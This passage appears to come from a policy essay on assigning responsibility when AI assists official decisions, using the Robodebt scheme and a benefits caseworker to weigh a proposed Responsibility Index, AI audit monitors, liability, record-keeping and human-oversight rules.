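Two recent proposals would have regulators consider more than a machine's mistakes. Tontrup and Sprigman want them to consider how people behave when they regard an AI as a moral agent. Even a system with harmless output might make it easy for users to offload responsibility, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

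A risk assessment could miss this, since it would usually look for bad outputs, but it's less clear what a regulator should do about it. It could ban human names and first-person language from software that helps officials decide about people. The evidence for such a ban is thin, since Longin and colleagues found no difference between a talking assistant and a vibrating one. Engelmann and colleagues' experiment gives more support to a rule requiring blunt labels, though nobody has tested whether such labels still work on someone who sees them every day.

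The other proposal is a Responsibility Index for use with the AI Act. It would rate a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability. A complex system would need more risk management, an autonomous one would need stronger human oversight, and an unpredictable one would need to be easier to interpret and trace. Officials could rate a system again after an update or after it had learned from new data, since a machine can change a great deal after its first approval.

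However, all three factors describe the machine. The software in the benefits office only proposes stops, so it would rate low on autonomy even if staff approved nearly everything it proposed. Robodebt's averaging rule was simple and predictable, so it would have looked fairly safe on two of the three factors. The index needs at least one more factor that describes the overseers, such as how much time they have or how often they say no. Its thresholds also need testing before anyone attaches legal duties to them.

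*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) treats responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour, and holds that AI can take on part of it while people keep ultimate responsibility. Because some systems act too fast for people to supervise, the paper suggests that other AI systems monitor them, alert human operators and run regular audits. In the benefits office, an automated audit could reveal that families with irregular shifts kept winning their appeals, which a caseworker who sees one file at a time would miss. But if the monitor can also approve decisions, the caseworker gains another participant to rely on, so it would be safer to let it only raise alarms.

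### The case against new rules

Critics can argue that none of this is necessary because people already have the relevant duties. Cases from deployed systems support this argument. Robodebt was unlawful without any special rule about algorithms. The Dutch regulator fined the tax authority under data protection law, the claims that survived against UnitedHealth concern contracts and good faith, and Air Canada lost under ordinary law. If AI's ethical failures trace back to people's choices, as *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* maintains, those people's ordinary duties should cover the failures.

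New rules could even weaken the old ones. A department that has trained its overseers, kept its logs and filed its assessment may feel it has done enough, and may say so in court. Public money spent on compliance also can't be spent on caseworkers. Medsker and Virmani regret the EU's retreat from regulation, but they think organisations could adopt all of their recommendations without waiting for new laws.

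The weak point in the critics' argument is the assumption that somebody will enforce the existing duties. Australian officials had legal advice about income averaging before Robodebt began, and the scheme still ran for more than four years. The mother already had a right to her benefits, but she lacked a prompt explanation and some way of knowing that a score had put her file in the queue. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems to help make decisions about people will have to inform them. This new duty would make her existing rights easier to use. The critics seem right that the office doesn't need a new definition of negligence, but they underestimate how much an existing right depends on information that only the office has.

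### What each rule would change for the caseworker

Each kind of rule would affect the caseworker at a different point.

| Kind of rule | What it mainly addresses | What would change in the benefits office | What could go on as before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | Conduct | She would learn what the score leaves out and could refuse a stop without a reprimand | She might still have ninety seconds per file |
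| Liability | Blame and conduct | The department would compensate the family and have a financial reason to prevent the next mistake | She might never hear that the stop was wrong |
| Records | Dark areas, and blame for people out of sight | An investigator could see that the manager set the threshold and that nobody assessed hardship | Readers might blame her as much as before |
| Limits on delegation | Conduct | Nobody could stop the money before trying to reach the mother | She could make the call carelessly |

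Some of these rules would affect her feelings indirectly, though none is aimed mainly at them. If she has to speak to the mother, she can no longer treat the family as a number at the top of a file. Oversight rules that gave her a choice in name only, like the useless buttons in the drone experiment, could also make her feel guilty about stops she couldn't prevent, and her guilt wouldn't help any family.

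The rules also depend on one another. A duty to telephone is hard to enforce without a record of the call, and a record of the threshold is little use to the mother if nobody has to act on it. Liability could create a financial reason to fund some of the calls by making mistakes more expensive.

A phone call would probably have been enough for this family, because the mother could have explained her irregular shifts. But if each call takes 15 minutes and the office reviews 400 files a week, calling every family would take 100 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs. If the department won't hire anyone, the manager will have to raise the threshold and let more overpayments through.
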